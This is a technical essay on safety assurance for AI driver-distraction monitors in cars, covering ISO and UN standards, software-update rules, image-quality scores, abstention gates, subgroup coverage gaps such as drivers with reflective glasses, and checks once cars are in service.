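The standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a programming fault. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers functional insufficiencies, where everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough, as when a monitor treats naturally narrow eyes as closed. ISO's *Road vehicles* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both to AI in vehicles. It describes ISO 21448 as applying where safety depends on situational awareness from sensors and algorithms, especially in emergency intervention and driving automation. A monitor that supervises partial automation fits this description well, and although the case is less clear for a monitor that only warns, the same method is useful there too.

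ISO/PAS 8800 sets no pass mark for a learned component. ISO considers detailed requirements impossible because AI has too many uses and changes too quickly, so the document gives principles for building an assurance argument for each project. Hawkins restates many of its requirements. The developer must trace the data requirements back to safety requirements, set pass and fail criteria for every test case, and test the learned component both alone and within the complete system. The developer must also report any part of the input space where the component does not meet its requirements. For a driver monitor, this means telling the vehicle's designers which faces, glasses or lighting conditions it cannot handle, so that they can add other protection.

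Hawkins also wants people outside the development team to create the final test data. In his example, the training images come from German roads although the car will drive in the UK, so the developers have to find and remove signs that do not appear on British roads. A monitor developer who trains on drivers from one country and sells in another has a similar problem, but deleting images will not solve it, because the developer needs images of faces that are missing from the training data.

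Once the AI is released, ISO/PAS 8800 provides for collecting field data, periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument, and re-training, re-validating and re-approving the AI. ISO lists the 2024 edition as due for revision. Hawkins's example is a single fixed model, so it doesn't show how to argue that a model is safe when it changes in each customer's car.

Changes after approval fall under a separate regulation, *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021), which requires manufacturers to have a certified system for managing software updates. The certificate lasts up to three years and covers the manufacturer's processes, so it doesn't show that any particular update is safe. For each update, the manufacturer must record its purpose, the approved systems it may affect, and confirmation that it passed verification and validation. The manufacturer must also assess whether existing test results still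 cover the vehicle after the change. Retraining a shared model clearly raises that question, because all of the model's outputs may have changed.

It is less clear whether the regulation covers a model that learns inside the car. The regulation defines an update as "a package used to upgrade software to a new version", including a change of configuration parameters. This definition covers parameters that a carmaker trains on its servers and sends to the car, but parameters trained in the car are not delivered in a package and may have no version number. The manufacturer must still be able to identify every software version and hold data, such as a checksum, for detecting changes to it. A fine-tuned parameter file would not match the approved file's checksum.

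The European Commission similarly requires that, where the vehicle's technology allows, inspectors at periodic roadworthiness tests can electronically check the integrity of the distraction warning (ADDW) software. A practical design would keep the approved model unchanged, with its own checksum, and store each driver's additions in a separate file with fixed limits. The approval authority would still have to accept those limits. The Commission's rules require manufacturers to explain how the system can be tuned if a vehicle is adapted for a driver with special needs, but the annexes contain no procedure for re-testing it after tuning.

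The rules on software updates have recently become stricter. The United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026) confirms that amendments to the regulation have been binding since 4 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* summarises a paper on how to interpret them. Under that interpretation, if an update requires the manufacturer to assess a type approval, that approval needs its own software identification number, unless no updates are planned for the system concerned. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* states that, in the EU, the update rules have applied to new complete vehicles since 7 July 2026 if the manufacturer's later updates affect approved characteristics. An update can also invalidate earlier safety work, and Talasila's *Analysis on Impact of SUMS(R156) Update on Functional Safety* (2026) offers a checklist for finding which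 ISO 26262 documents it affects.

### When the monitor cannot read the driver

A monitor needs a measure of image quality so that it does not give an answer when the image is unusable, for example completely black. In *DmsFIQA*, Guo, Lin and colleagues at the carmaker Great Wall Motor and the German research centre DFKI developed such a measure for faces in cars. They filmed 100 volunteers for 15 seconds at a time in colour and infrared, with masks, glasses, caps and hands partly covering some of the faces. Two vision-language models, CLIP and BLIP-2, rated each image for visibility, occlusion, head pose, lighting, blur and cropping. For images of middling quality, a face-recognition model refined the rating by measuring how closely the image matched a clear picture of the same person. They then trained a small network to predict the final score, from 0 to 1.

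General-purpose quality measures gave most in-car images similar scores. The middle 80% of their scores fell within a range 0.24 to 0.34 points wide, depending on the measure, compared with 0.68 for the new measure. A wider spread makes it easier to choose a cut-off. Requiring a score of at least 0.2 kept 85% of the images and lowered a face-recognition system's error rate from 7.9% to 7.6%. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 kept 15% of the images and lowered the error rate to 5.7%. The caption of the results table calls these figures "illustrative, realistic", so they may not be actual measurements.

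Developers should not use this score unchanged in a monitor, because an image that is good for recognising someone is not always good for judging whether they are distracted. Guo and colleagues lower the score for a face that looks down or far to the side, so a monitor that discarded low-scoring images would discard many that show a driver looking at a phone. It would be better to check whether the features the software needs, such as the eyelids and irises, are visible, and to treat a lowered head as evidence about the driver. The score is also untested on older faces, because the volunteers were aged 21 to 47.

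Good image quality doesn't guarantee a correct answer, so the monitor should also estimate its own uncertainty. The simplest measure is the probability of the class it chose. Another is entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. The monitor can abstain (withhold its answer) when the uncertainty is too high.

Qiu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling*, trained a separate model, the gate, to predict when the monitor's answer is wrong. The monitor used heart rate and skin conductance as well as colour video to class drivers as under high or low demand. The gate's inputs were the monitor's confidence, the quality of the bodily signals, and whether the video alone led to a different answer. The table gives averages over four training runs. The last row is calculated from the published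 coverage and class sizes.

| | Always answers | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (share of cases answered) | 100% | 84.4% |
| High-demand cases classed as low | 17.4% | 5.3% |
| High-demand cases with no answer | 0% | 12.7% |
| High-demand cases not recognised, in total | 17.4% | 18.0% |
| Low-demand cases with no answer | 0% | About 39% |

The gate, which abstained on the least confident answers, left 10.3% of high-demand cases classed as low, compared with 14.7% for random abstention at the same coverage. Confidence and entropy gave identical results because they rank cases in the same order when there are only two classes.

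However, the gate did not help the monitor recognise more high-demand drivers, so its benefit depends entirely on what the car does when the monitor abstains. If the car does nothing, 18.0% of high-demand drivers get no response, slightly more than before. If the car warns at every abstention, that share falls to 5.3%, but it also warns in about 39% of low-demand cases. A different version of the gate abstained on only 4.5% of cases and could use a slower vision-language model's answer instead. It reduced misses to 7.2% but raised false alarms from 3 to 131 out of 466 low-demand cases. The slower model also took 8.6 seconds per case, too long for a warning due after 3.5 seconds.

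The demand labels also followed the driving scenario closely. A classifier given only the scenario had a macro-F1 of 0.737, compared with 0.744 for the monitor. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this and do not present the task as a diagnosis of stress. The study is good evidence about how to evaluate abstention, but its percentages may not apply to distraction or drowsiness.

The right response to an abstention depends on how long it lasts and who is controlling the car. No message is needed if the driver blocks the camera's view for half a second while turning the wheel. If the view stays blocked, the car should tell the driver that the warning is unavailable and, if possible, why. The European Commission's ADDW rules require a failure signal if something permanently covers the camera, but make it optional for temporary failures. They also allow the distraction warnings to switch off automatically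 in both cases. A developer should go further and show a message on the dashboard within Euro NCAP's ten-second limit.

When the monitor cannot read the driver, a message is enough if the driver is controlling the car and notices the message. Under partial automation, the driver may be asleep. The car should first ask them to uncover the camera or respond in another way, such as by holding the wheel, and then ask them to take over. It should not simply stop steering, because they may be unable to react. After the drive, it can keep partial automation off until the monitor can read the driver again.

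### When abstention leaves one group without protection

In an invented example, a developer tests a distraction monitor on 1,000 drivers, 50 of whom wear glasses that reflect the infrared lamps. Each driver enters a dangerous state 100 times, and the monitor gives no warning when it abstains.

| | Dangerous states | No answer | Answered but missed | Warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other drivers (950) | 95,000 | 1,900 | 3,724 | 89,376 (94%) |
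| Drivers with reflective glasses (50) | 5,000 | 3,500 | 75 | 1,425 (28.5%) |
| All drivers | 100,000 | 5,400 | 3,799 | 90,801 (91%) |

The drivers with glasses got no warning in 71.5% of dangerous states, but the developer can truthfully report results that hide this. Across all drivers, the monitor answered in 94.6% of cases and missed only 4.0% of the dangerous states among them. A separate result for the drivers with glasses also looks good, with only 5% missed, because it excludes the cases the monitor did not answer.

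Abstention may have made these drivers less safe. If the monitor had been forced to answer in the 3,500 uncertain cases and been right in 45% of them, it would have given another 1,575 warnings and caught 60% of the group's dangerous states instead of 28.5%. Warning at every abstention isn't a solution, because the monitor would probably abstain just as often during normal driving, and each of those abstentions would cause a false alarm.

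The safety case should therefore count an abstention during a dangerous state as a miss, just as the test plan counts a miss when the camera cannot find the face. It should also set a minimum coverage for each driver. Telling the driver that the monitor is unavailable doesn't restore the protection, so the developer still has to improve the lamps, the camera or the model.

Qiu and colleagues found a similar concentration in real data, where each of their three hardest groups consisted of one participant in one scenario. They also found that gate settings chosen on validation data did not keep the same error rate on the test groups.

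### Checks in service

Once cars are on the road, the carmaker no longer has labels. It should be able to notice that something is wrong without video, using simple counts that the car can keep.

| Count | What it may reveal | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time without a readable face | Unsuitable glasses or posture, or a fault in the camera or lamps | Tell the driver, then inspect the camera |
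| Alerts per hour, compared with other cars of the same model | A wrong threshold, or a driver who is often distracted | Recalibrate and see whether the rate falls |
| Trips on which the driver turns warnings off soon after an alert | False alarms or annoyance | Offer a recalibration |
| Emergency braking or lane departures while the monitor reports an attentive driver | Misses | Investigate if the rate is unusually high |
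| Disagreements between the adapted and shared models | An adapted model that has gone wrong | Stop using the adapted model and re-test it |

None of these counts proves that the monitor has failed, since even an attentive driver needs emergency braking when a child runs into the road. Missed distractions are especially hard to detect, because a monitor that never warns can produce the same counts as one watching a very careful driver. A carmaker should therefore also recruit a small group of owners who agree to separate recordings, and have annotators check these for distractions the monitor missed.

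Even the counts are data about a driver, so the EU's limits on retention and third-party access may apply to them. The safest design uses them inside the car and deletes them when they are no longer needed. If the authority agrees, the car could send totals for a software version with no name, time or place. The ADDW annexes do not require manufacturers to report how the system performs in service, so a developer has to plan these checks itself.

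One driver's high alert count should not trigger a recall, because some drivers will reach high counts by chance. If drivers typically get four alerts in 20 hours and alerts occur independently, a driver with that underlying rate has about a 0.8% chance of getting ten or more. Among a million such drivers, about 8,000 would reach that number by chance in every 20 hours of driving. The first response to a high count should therefore be to recalibrate or inspect that car, and the carmaker should look for high counts that cluster by camera supplier, software version or vehicle model.

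Before sales begin, the carmaker should set the conditions for stronger action. A reasonable rule would require a corrective update if follow-up tests show that the monitor exceeds the limits for misses or false alarms in a group of drivers. If the monitor gives such a group no effective warning, or lets partial automation continue with a sleeping driver, the carmaker should treat this as a safety defect, inform the authority and restrict the automation until a remedy is available. The UN regulation provides for updates that serve a recall, so a recall doesn't have to involve a workshop visit. But new software will not be enough if the lamps cannot light the driver's eyes through common glasses.

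Every corrective update needs a test on new drivers. Personal parameters trained on top of the old shared model may not work with the new one, so the car has to discard them and adapt the new model to the driver again. Until that is complete, the drivers who most depended on adaptation have a model that may not work for them, and the car should tell them so.
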